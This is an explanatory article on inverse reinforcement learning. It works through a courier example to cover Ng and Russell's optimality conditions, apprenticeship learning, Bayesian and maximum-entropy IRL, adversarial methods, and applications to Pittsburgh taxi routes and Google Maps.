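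A smaller version shows why. Suppose that a courier passes two junctions and can keep left or right at each. Its author wants it to keep to the same side at both, and doesn't mind which. The state at the second junction does not record the first choice, so a route's value is the sum of a part that depends on the first choice and a part that depends on the second. It follows that

J(left, left) + J(right, right) = J(left, right) + J(right, left)

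If both consistent routes were worth more than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. Therefore, no reward of this form can express the author's wish. The problem disappears if the state at the second junction includes the earlier choice, because the reward can then penalise a change of side. But trying to put everything relevant into the state may create far more states than an agent can learn about.

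Abel and colleagues also give an efficient linear programming method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. To use it, whoever writes the reward must know the environment. They applied the method to random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks could not be expressed by any reward. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

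## How can a reward be worked out from an expert's behaviour?

People can often demonstrate a task that they cannot put into a formula. Parr (2024) asks in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* what a person is optimising when riding a bicycle, a question few cyclists could answer. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the demonstration and infers a reward that would explain it. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave algorithms for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

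Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the states, actions, transition function, discount factor and expert's behaviour, given either as a complete policy or as a set of demonstrations. It then searches for a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal.

One of Russell's motives was scientific. People and animals have no reward function that an observer can see directly, so a scientist has to infer one, as the forum LessWrong explains in its article on IRL. Course slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. The other motive was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a task by watching someone do it.

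Control theorists had already asked the same question. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a fixed rule for steering a system and looked for every measure of success that the rule optimises. Kalman solved this for linear systems with a single control and quadratic losses. The *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning* still lists "inverse optimal control" as a synonym for IRL.

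Economists have also inferred rewards from behaviour. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) modelled how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Each month a bus came in, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and an overhaul or replacement, according to Iskhakov's teaching notes. Rust's algorithm starts with an estimate of the costs behind these choices, solves the decision problem for that estimate, and adjusts the estimate until the model fits what Zurcher did. Russell cites Rust's work, and O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connects Rust's algorithm to the two machine-learning methods described below.

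### Why not just copy the actions?

A simpler way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning, which treats demonstrations as examples of the right action in each state. The textbook chapter *Imitation Learning* presents it as likelihood maximisation, in which the learner picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. To do this, it maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded state-action pairs. If the expert courier always walks from A to C, the clone does too.

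Cloning needs no reward and no knowledge of how the environment works. With plenty of examples and conditions that stay the same, it may be enough. But a clone has no examples to follow in states the expert never visited, and its own mistakes can lead it into them. A clone that errs on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps.

A clone also can't adapt when the task changes. If repairs close the path between C and D, the cloned courier still walks to C, where the only action it has learned is to take that path. A courier with the intended reward would cut through the flower bed instead.

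Ng and Russell wanted the reward and not only the policy because a reward still defines the task when the route has to change. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes this as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning. It holds only if the inferred reward is right about the new situation as well as the old one. A robotics project described in University of Toronto course slides relied on this assumption. Researchers had a four-legged robot cross a simple board, labelled about 20 of the best places to put a foot, and learned a reward from those labels and the best path for the body. They then used the reward to plan routes over terrain held out of the training.

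### Which rewards make the expert optimal?

Ng and Russell attach rewards to states, so R(s) is what the agent collects for being in s. The courier fits this form if it collects g at G and −c at B, and moves on from G to a final state where it collects nothing. Each reward now arrives one step later than before, which multiplies the value of both routes by 0.9 and leaves their order unchanged.

Write the rewards as a column R with one entry per state, and the values of the expert's policy as a column V. Let P_expert be a table with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, containing the probability of each move when the agent takes the expert's action. P_a is the same table for an alternative action a. The Bellman equation for the expert is then

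V = R + γP_expert V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_expert)^(-1) R

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse matrix equals I + γP_expert + γ²P_expert² + …, so, like the occupancy measure, it counts the expert's discounted future visits to each state, here from each starting state.

A policy is optimal exactly when no one-step departure from it pays. For each state and each alternative action, taking the expert's action must be worth at least as much as taking a once and then returning to the expert's policy:

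R + γP_expert V ≥ R + γP_a V

The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so R cancels, as the lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also set out. Dividing by γ and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)^(-1) R ≥ 0 in every state, for every alternative action a

Read from right to left, the formula converts the rewards into long-run values, then uses those values to compare where the expert's action leads with where action a leads.

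The courier has a choice only at A, where the expert walks to C and the alternative is to cut through B. From C, the courier reaches G two steps later, so V(C) = 0.81g. From B, it pays c at once and reaches G one step later, so V(B) = 0.9g − c. The condition is V(C) − V(B) ≥ 0, or

c ≥ 0.09g

If a delivery is worth 10, the flower penalty must be at least 0.9. The intended penalty of 5 satisfies this, but so does a penalty of 5,000. A reward of zero everywhere also fits the expert's behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. Even g = −10 with c = 0 fits, because delivery is then punished and the courier takes the longer route to delay it.

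Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell recognised in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer, even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. The condition also assumes a flawless expert. If the courier walked on nine days and cut on the tenth, both routes would have to be optimal, which requires c to be exactly 0.9.

### Choosing one reward from many

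Ng and Russell added two rules of thumb to pick a single reward. One is to prefer a reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best action by a wide margin. The other is to prefer small rewards, and ideally rewards of zero in most states. Their algorithm therefore maximises

(sum over states of the margin over the next best action) − λ × (sum of the absolute values of the rewards)

subject to the condition above and to a cap on the size of each reward. Without the cap, the algorithm could widen the margin indefinitely by multiplying every reward. The coefficient λ sets how much simplicity counts. Since all the constraints are linear and the objective can be put in linear form, a computer can solve the problem efficiently by linear programming.

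In the courier's case, the margin at A is V(C) − V(B). Keeping the final state's reward at 0 and letting the other rewards vary, this works out as

R(C) + 0.9R(D) − R(B) − 0.09R(G)

With a cap of 10, the programme sets each reward to +10 if its coefficient in this formula is positive and −10 if it is negative. If λ exceeds the coefficient's absolute value, the programme sets the reward to 0 instead.

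| | R(B), flower bed | R(C), path | R(D), path | R(G), delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | −5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| λ below 0.09 | −10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| λ from 0.09 to 0.9 | −10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| λ from 0.9 to 1 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| λ above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No value of λ produces a positive reward for delivery. Both routes end at G, so the expert's choice between them is very weak evidence of what a delivery is worth. The programme instead puts the reward on the places where the routes differ. All of these rewards make walking optimal in the garden where the expert worked. But if the courier could turn back at C, each of the three non-zero rewards from the programme would make it shuttle between A and C forever.

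Every row of the table uses the same demonstrations, and only λ, which the engineer chooses, changes. Preferring wide margins and simple rewards is a reasonable convention, but it is not evidence about what the expert wants. Amin, Jiang and Singh point out that picking one reward by such a rule does not establish how well or how safely it will work in other tasks. Lazzati and Metelli similarly note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that rewards that explain the same behaviour may lead to different policies in a new environment. Some later methods therefore estimate the whole feasible reward set and postpone choosing one reward, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli explain in *Offline Inverse RL*.

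Ng and Russell's experiments were more favourable to their rules. In one, an agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid from the lower left corner to the upper right. It moves in one of the four compass directions, with a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The Gradient shows that only one square carried a reward, and that the inferred reward became simpler as λ increased. The programmer Shaz-5 repeated the experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and recovered a reward close to the true one. A rule that favours rewards of zero in most states suits this grid, where 24 of the 25 true rewards are zero. The expert's policy also gives a move for every square, which is far more choices than the courier's single decision.

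A second experiment used the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car's position and speed vary continuously, so an algorithm cannot list a separate reward for each state. Ng and Russell instead built the reward from 26 overlapping bell-shaped functions and used the algorithm to set their weights. The true reward was −1 for every step, which a weighted sum of these functions can approximate well.

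These two experiments assume that the expert's action in every state is known. Usually only recordings of the expert's behaviour are available, and Ng and Russell proposed a method for this case. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward function's weights and finds the best policy for them. It then looks for new weights under which the expert does better than all the policies found so far, and repeats the process. Ng and Russell tested this method in a third experiment, on a continuous version of the grid.

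### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng kept this back-and-forth method but changed its goal from identifying the expert's reward to finding a policy that does as well as the expert.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s and w is the list of weights, then R(s) = w·φ(s). The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average:

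μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The value of a policy is then w·μ(π). This has the same form as η·R, the value in terms of occupancy measures, but features can group many states together. Abbeel and Ng described a highway with 15 features, even though the cars on it could be arranged in a vast number of ways.

Now suppose that a learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights w whose length ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of their squares, is at most 1,

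|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The calculation depends on the expert's true weights only through their length. A learner that matches the expert's features therefore matches the expert's value, whatever the expert cares about, as long as the features cover it. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, but a learner that matches a poor expert will do about as poorly.

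The algorithm reaches such a match in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

We return to the courier who can turn back at C. The features count entries into the flower bed and deliveries, as in the earlier sections. The expert walks, so its feature expectations are (0, 0.81). The algorithm starts from a policy of cutting, which has feature expectations of (1, 0.9).

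| Round | Margin t | Weights (flower bed, delivery) | Best policy for these weights | Its feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | (−1.00, −0.09) | Shuttling | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 0.60 | (−0.67, 0.74) | Walking | (0, 0.81) |
| 3 | 0 | Stop | | |

The expert tramples fewer flowers than cutting does and delivers slightly later, so the first weights penalise both trampling and delivering. The best policy under those weights is never to arrive. The next weights must also rank the expert above shuttling, so they reward delivery, and walking becomes the best policy.

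The algorithm has copied the expert perfectly, but its final weights imply a flower penalty of 9 for a delivery worth 10, when the intended penalty is 5. The 9 comes from the failed attempts, cutting and shuttling. The algorithm chooses the weights that put the expert ahead of both by the largest margin, which happens when the two attempts score the same, at a penalty of 9. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner's attempts so far, while the learner keeps looking for a policy that the classifier can't separate from the expert's. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

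The algorithm ends with a list of policies, at least one of which does as well as the expert to within ε. An engineer can inspect them and pick one, or the computer can find a mixture of policies whose average feature expectations are close to the expert's. With a mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start of each task and follows it throughout.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is limited, because each new policy reduces the remaining distance by at least a certain factor. They also calculate how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's feature expectations. With k features and a permitted failure probability of δ, it suffices to have

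m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

This formula does not depend on the number of states. It gives about 1,750 demonstrations for two features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and an error of at most 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return). That is a lot for a courier with one decision to make, but the formula covers the worst case, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in their experiments.

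### Tests on a grid and a simulated highway

The first test used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks with one feature each. About a tenth of the blocks carried a reward, and 30% of moves went in a random direction instead of the chosen one. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three ways of copying actions. One repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the demonstrations, and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used the expert's typical actions within each block.

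The algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while the methods that copied actions needed far more. The two block-based methods never reached the expert's level, because a single rule for a whole block was too crude. When Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithm the locations of the rewarded blocks, but not the sizes of the rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

The test favoured IRL because the expert was optimal, the features could express the true reward exactly, and the algorithm had an exact model of the grid, which the copying methods did not use. A cloning method that generalised better across squares would have been a stronger baseline. Still, the result supports the basic argument for IRL, that learning 64 weights is easier than learning the right action in each of 16,384 squares.

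In the second test, one researcher drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled faster than the other traffic and could change lanes or leave the road. Five features recorded which lane or verge the car was in, and ten recorded its distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each style.

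| Driving style | Time in collision, human | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

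The drivers in the last two rows spent the same share of time in collisions, but one was aiming for cars and the other was ignoring them. The weights reflect this difference, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm had reproduced each style qualitatively, but some figures matched less closely. For example, the human who was trying to hit cars spent 47% of the time in the right lane, compared with 58% for the learned policy.

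Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure regret. They also chose the policies by eye. The test therefore shows that two minutes of driving can be enough to imitate a style in a simple simulator, but it is only weak evidence that the weights capture what the driver wanted.

### A person still chooses the features

Knox and colleagues found designers of driving rewards tuning the weights by trial and error. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm replaces that tuning. The engineer still chooses the features, so the algorithm can correct a badly weighted reward but not one with a missing feature.

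Suppose the courier's engineer lists delivery as the only feature, and the algorithm starts from shuttling. The expert's feature expectation is 0.81. Shuttling never delivers the parcel, so it scores 0. The algorithm therefore rewards delivery and finds the policy of cutting through the flower bed, which scores 0.9. It then stops, because cutting nine times out of ten and shuttling the rest of the time matches the expert's 0.81 exactly. Under the intended reward this mixture is worth 3.6, a regret of 4.5, which is worse than the regret of 4.1 when the reward's author forgot the flower penalty.

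The mathematics is still correct, because the mixture does as well as the expert under every reward that depends only on delivery. An engineer might notice that the expert delivers later than necessary, but that could mean either that the expert cares about something missing from the list or that the expert is not very good at the job.

Abbeel and Ng show that a small omission from the features does limited harm. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by at most some amount in every state, the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to that amount. When the missing feature is the flower bed, this bound still allows a large shortfall, because the true reward and the weighted sum differ greatly there.

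An engineer who is unsure what matters can include more features. In the extreme case, with a separate feature for every combination of state and action, the weights can express any reward of the form R(s, a). An irrelevant feature doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it increases the number of demonstrations needed. Replacing the 64 block features on the large grid with one feature per square would multiply the number of demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's formula by more than 400. They left automatic feature construction, and rewards that are not weighted sums of features, to future work.

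## How do later methods cope with imperfect experts and large problems?

Ng and Russell's condition holds only if the expert takes the best action every time. If the courier keeps off the flowers on nine days and cuts across them on the tenth, the only flower penalty that satisfies the condition is 0.9, so a single lapse rules out the intended penalty of 5.

Lapses like this are normal in real data. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes driven by 102 people were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Drivers who took slower routes may have made mistakes, cared about something besides time, or had information the planner lacked.

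Later methods drop the assumption that the expert always takes the best action, and assume only that better actions are more likely. Problems with millions of states are also slow to solve, because to test a candidate reward, an algorithm has to work out how someone with that reward would behave.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each of the expert's actions as evidence about the reward. They assume that the expert chooses actions with probability

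P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b))

where the sum covers every action b available in the state. Researchers call such an expert Boltzmann-rational. The number β measures how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always choosing the best action.

For the courier, walking is worth 0.81g and cutting is worth 0.9g − c. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

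log(P(walk) / P(cut)) = β(c − 0.09g)

With β = 1 and the intended reward, the right side is 4.1, so the courier walks 98.4% of the time. An observer who knows this frequency exactly can work out only the value of β(c − 0.09g). A delivery worth 20 with a flower penalty of 5.9 would produce the same frequency, and so would a less reliable courier with β = 0.5 and a penalty of 9.1.

Unlike a perfect agent, the courier behaves differently when all the rewards are scaled by the same factor. If the delivery reward and the penalty were both doubled, the courier would walk 99.97% of the time, because the same lapse would lose more reward.

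The method also needs a prior, P(R), which says how plausible each reward was before anyone watched the expert. If the expert's policy stays the same throughout, the probabilities of the separate actions multiply, and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the plausibility of each reward after the demonstrations:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose the observer knows that g = 10 and β = 1, and considers four flower penalties equally plausible at first.

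| Flower penalty | Chance of walking on a given day | Posterior after ten walks | Posterior after nine walks and one cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9% | under 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 3.0% | 57.2% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 44.5% | 42.8% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 52.5% | under 0.001% |

Under the old rule, ten walks would fit the last three penalties equally well, and one cut in ten days would eliminate all four. Here the cut nearly eliminates the penalty of 20, but the intended penalty remains plausible. The penalty of 2 is now slightly more probable, because a courier with a penalty of 5 would usually cut less often.

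An engineer still has to choose one policy despite this uncertainty about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best choice is the optimal policy for the average reward over the posterior. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. After the nine walks and one cut, the average penalty is 3.3, well above 0.9, so the courier should walk.

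The prior can encode knowledge about the problem. A prior that favours rewards near zero suits problems where few states matter, and for adventure games Ramachandran and Amir used one in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. They also show that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their method. The algorithm's penalty on large rewards corresponds to a Laplace prior, and the algorithm returns the most probable reward under that prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The coefficient λ therefore reflects an assumption about which rewards are plausible before any behaviour is observed.

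There are usually far too many possible reward functions to list in a table, so the method draws samples from the posterior. An algorithm called PolicyWalk moves through a grid of reward functions. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward function and accepts or rejects it based on how probable it is compared with the current one. It stores the current optimal policy and solves the control problem again only when a move makes that policy suboptimal.

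Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They recorded two imperfect agents, one that stopped learning just short of the optimal policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The rewards inferred by Bayesian IRL were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and policies trained on the Bayesian rewards lost less value. But Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

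### Maximum entropy

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm tolerates an imperfect expert because it only needs to match the expert's feature expectations. But very different behaviours can produce the same feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on that one.

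Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the matches by the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's features, they take the most random one, because any other would show preferences that the features don't call for. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z

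where f lists the features collected along the path, w is a list of weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7.

This formula goes wrong when the environment involves chance. Gleave and Toyer give an example with a safe route to a goal and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time but otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The path formula treats the expert as able to choose the lucky outcome, with a penalty of only log 2, or 0.69 units of reward. For a small enough discount factor, it predicts that the expert will take the shortcut.

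Ziebart and others later corrected this by counting only the randomness in the expert's own choices, which they call causal entropy. The problem becomes

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ H(π(· | sₜ))] subject to μ(π) = μ_E

where H is the entropy of the policy in a state, and μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the policy and the expert. The standard way to solve a problem with constraints is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, a price for violating it. Here there is one multiplier per feature, and together they act as the reward weights w. For given weights, the policy maximises w·μ(π) plus its entropy.

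In a single state, this means choosing probabilities q_a to maximise Σ q_a Q(s, a) − Σ q_a log q_a. At the maximum, Q(s, a) − log q_a must be the same for every action, since otherwise it would pay to shift probability from one action to another. So q_a is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and substituting this back gives the value of the state. The results are the soft Bellman equations:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

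Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γE[V(s')]

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These equations replace the largest action value in the ordinary Bellman equations with a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. They describe the entropy-regularised courier from earlier, with the temperature α set to 1.

### One step of learning

The weights that solve this problem also make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible, at least when the demonstrations reflect the environment's true probabilities. An algorithm can find them by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving in the direction that raises the log probability fastest, which is

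μ_E − μ(π_w)

that is, the expert's features minus the model's. If the model tramples more flowers than the expert, the weight on trampling goes down.

Take the courier who can't turn back, with one feature for entering the flower bed and one for delivery. Walking has feature expectations of (0, 0.81), and cutting has (1, 0.9). An expert who walks 98.4% of the time averages (0.016, 0.811). With both weights at zero, the model picks each route half the time and averages (0.5, 0.855). The difference is

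(0.016, 0.811) − (0.5, 0.855) = (−0.484, −0.044)

Adding this to the weights makes the reward for walking 0.49 higher than the reward for cutting, so the model now gives walking a probability of 62%. The next step repeats the calculation with the new weights.

The weights settle at −4.07 for trampling and −0.37 for delivery. With these weights the model walks 98.4% of the time, the same as the expert. But the delivery weight is negative, while the expert values a delivery at 10. Cutting delivers a step earlier, so the algorithm accounts for part of the expert's reluctance to cut by putting a small penalty on delivery. If the courier could turn back at C, the best policy under these weights would be to never arrive.

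More data would not let an observer learn c or g separately, but it does give more precise estimates of what the data can reveal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They measure the error by its effect on behaviour, so changes to the weights that don't affect behaviour don't count as error. An observer could estimate the courier's 4.1 with a standard error of about 0.25 after 1,000 trips and about 0.08 after 10,000.

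They also show that the two views of the method, maximising the probability of the recorded actions and matching features, give the same answer on a finite set of demonstrations if the environment is deterministic. If it isn't, the recorded outcomes depend partly on chance, and the two objectives differ by a correction term. This term can give the likelihood several peaks, and an algorithm can get stuck on one that isn't the highest.

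### Two models of an imperfect expert

The Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy models both make an action's probability grow exponentially with its value, but they use different values. The Boltzmann-rational model uses Q*, the value of taking an action and behaving perfectly afterwards. The maximum entropy model uses the soft action value, which assumes that the expert will keep choosing at random, so having several good options later makes an action more attractive.

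Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin on the same road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the driver first chooses between two roads, so the separate route gets a probability of one half and the other two get one quarter each. The roads may divide differently on the way back, which would change the Boltzmann-rational probabilities even though the routes are the same.

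The choice of model affects the inferred reward. Suppose the courier's path forks at C into two equally long branches, and the courier walks 65% of the time. Under the causal entropy model with g = 10, the inferred flower penalty is 0.9, the value at which the routes tie, because the fork alone makes walking more likely. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the fork has no effect, and the same 65% implies a penalty of 1.52.

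Economists had already derived the maximum entropy formulas from different assumptions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person receives the ordinary reward plus a private bonus or loss, called a shock, that varies from day to day and from action to action. The person sees the shocks and always takes the best action, but the behaviour looks random to an observer who doesn't see them. Rust's model of the superintendent replacing bus engines is one such model.

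Economists usually assume that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property. If an action's value without its shock is v, the probability that its total is below x is exp(−e^(−(x − v))), apart from a constant shift. The probability that every action's total is below x is the product of these terms:

exp(−e^(−x) × Σ e^v)

This is again a Gumbel distribution, centred on log Σ e^v. So the expected value of the best option is the same soft maximum as before, and the probability of choosing an action is again proportional to e^v. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof that the two models have the same action values and policy, provided the shocks average zero and have the right scale.

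The two are therefore indistinguishable in any record of states and actions, but they imply different things about the expert. The courier who cut on the tenth day may have had a lapse, or may have noticed that the bed was frozen solid, in which case cutting was the right decision.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that machine-learning researchers mostly want the reward so they can train agents, while economists want it so they can predict what people will do under untried policies. For example, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the country's long-standing heavy tax on new cars. They then predicted that lowering this tax and raising the tax on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Such a prediction requires the inferred preferences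 to hold under the new policy, which is a stronger requirement than reproducing the choices in the data.

### Avoiding a full solution at every step

Each learning step above has to solve the soft Bellman equations for the current weights to compute the model's feature expectations. This takes one line of arithmetic in the courier example, but for a robot with continuously varying joint angles it would take a complete run of reinforcement learning for every small change to the reward.

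Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the features without finding the policy. It collects paths from some convenient policy q and weights each one by exp(return) / q(path). Suppose q chooses the courier's route by tossing a coin. Under the intended reward, a walk has a weight of e^8.1 / 0.5 and a cut has a weight of e^4 / 0.5. Walks therefore receive 98.4% of the total weight, the same as their share in the maximum entropy model, without anyone having trained a courier to behave that way. The estimate is poor if q rarely takes high-reward paths, so the method improves q with a little reinforcement learning after each change to the reward.

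Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), by Ho and Ermon (2016), trains two neural networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner adjusts its policy to make them harder to tell apart. Training alternates between small updates to each network. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that GAIL and maximum causal entropy IRL are based on the same min-max problem.

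GAIL produces a policy, not a reward. If the learner copies the expert successfully, the best discriminator gives every state-action pair a 50% chance of being the expert's. Its output is then the same for trampling flowers as for walking round them, so it can't be used as a reward to train a new agent.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) changes the discriminator so that something useful remains. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method, and Gleave and Toyer explain its mathematics. The discriminator has the form

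D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where π is the learner's policy, which the algorithm knows, and f is the function to be learned. When the learner matches the expert, D is again one half everywhere. That now forces exp(f) to equal the expert's own action probabilities, so f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

For the courier, f is −0.02 for walking, −4.12 for cutting, and 0 for every step where there is no choice, including the delivery. Shaping the intended reward with its optimal values gives almost the same numbers. They are fine for ranking routes in the garden where the expert worked. But training does not determine f for steps that were impossible there, so f may be badly wrong in a garden where the courier can take them.

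AIRL therefore splits f into a reward and a shaping term:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Under certain conditions, g equals the expert's reward up to a constant. The reward must depend only on the state, the environment must be deterministic, and training must find the best possible solution, which is not guaranteed. All the states must also be linked to one another, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent can choose between them in one step from the same state. The courier's garden fails this last condition because no state offers a choice between G and anywhere else. A grid on which the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step also fails, but it passes if the agent may also stay put. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard robot simulations and Atari games meet the condition.

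Fu and colleagues report that the rewards AIRL learned still worked after significant changes to the environment, and that AIRL greatly outperformed earlier methods in these tests. However, the theorem about recovering the expert's own reward covers only a narrow class of problems.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The first large test of maximum entropy IRL used 12 weeks of GPS recordings from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. Ziebart and colleagues divided Pittsburgh's roads into more than 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. They learned the feature weights from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points.

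| Method | Distance shared with the actual route | Routes matched for at least 90% of their length | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

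The maximum margin method selects a reward that scores the recorded routes well above all others, which causes problems when the drivers are inconsistent. Maximum entropy performed best on every measure. It matched only about one percentage point more of the route distance than the Boltzmann-rational model, but gave the actual routes nearly three times the probability on average. Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came from learning the weights at all.

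*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same recordings to compare IRL with something close to behavioural cloning. The comparison models predicted a driver's next turn from the turns drivers had previously taken at that intersection, given their recent route or destination. The best of these models was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 93.2% for maximum entropy IRL and 46.4% for random guessing. Part of IRL's advantage came from information about traffic and the time of day, but it still reached 91.0% without that information.

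The reason seems to be the one Ng and Russell gave for wanting a reward. The copying models got worse when given more detail about the destination, because few earlier trips matched the details exactly. A learned penalty for narrow streets, however, applies to every narrow street, including those no driver in the data had used.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the largest published application, which covers a road network with 200 million states and uses 110 million training trips. Barnes and colleagues wanted a reward rather than a policy because a policy would need separate instructions for each destination, whereas a computer can calculate the reward of every road segment once, store the results, and run a fast route search for each request.

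They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. The table shows the results in nine metropolitan areas.

| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy, weighted sum of features | 45.2% | 49.1% |
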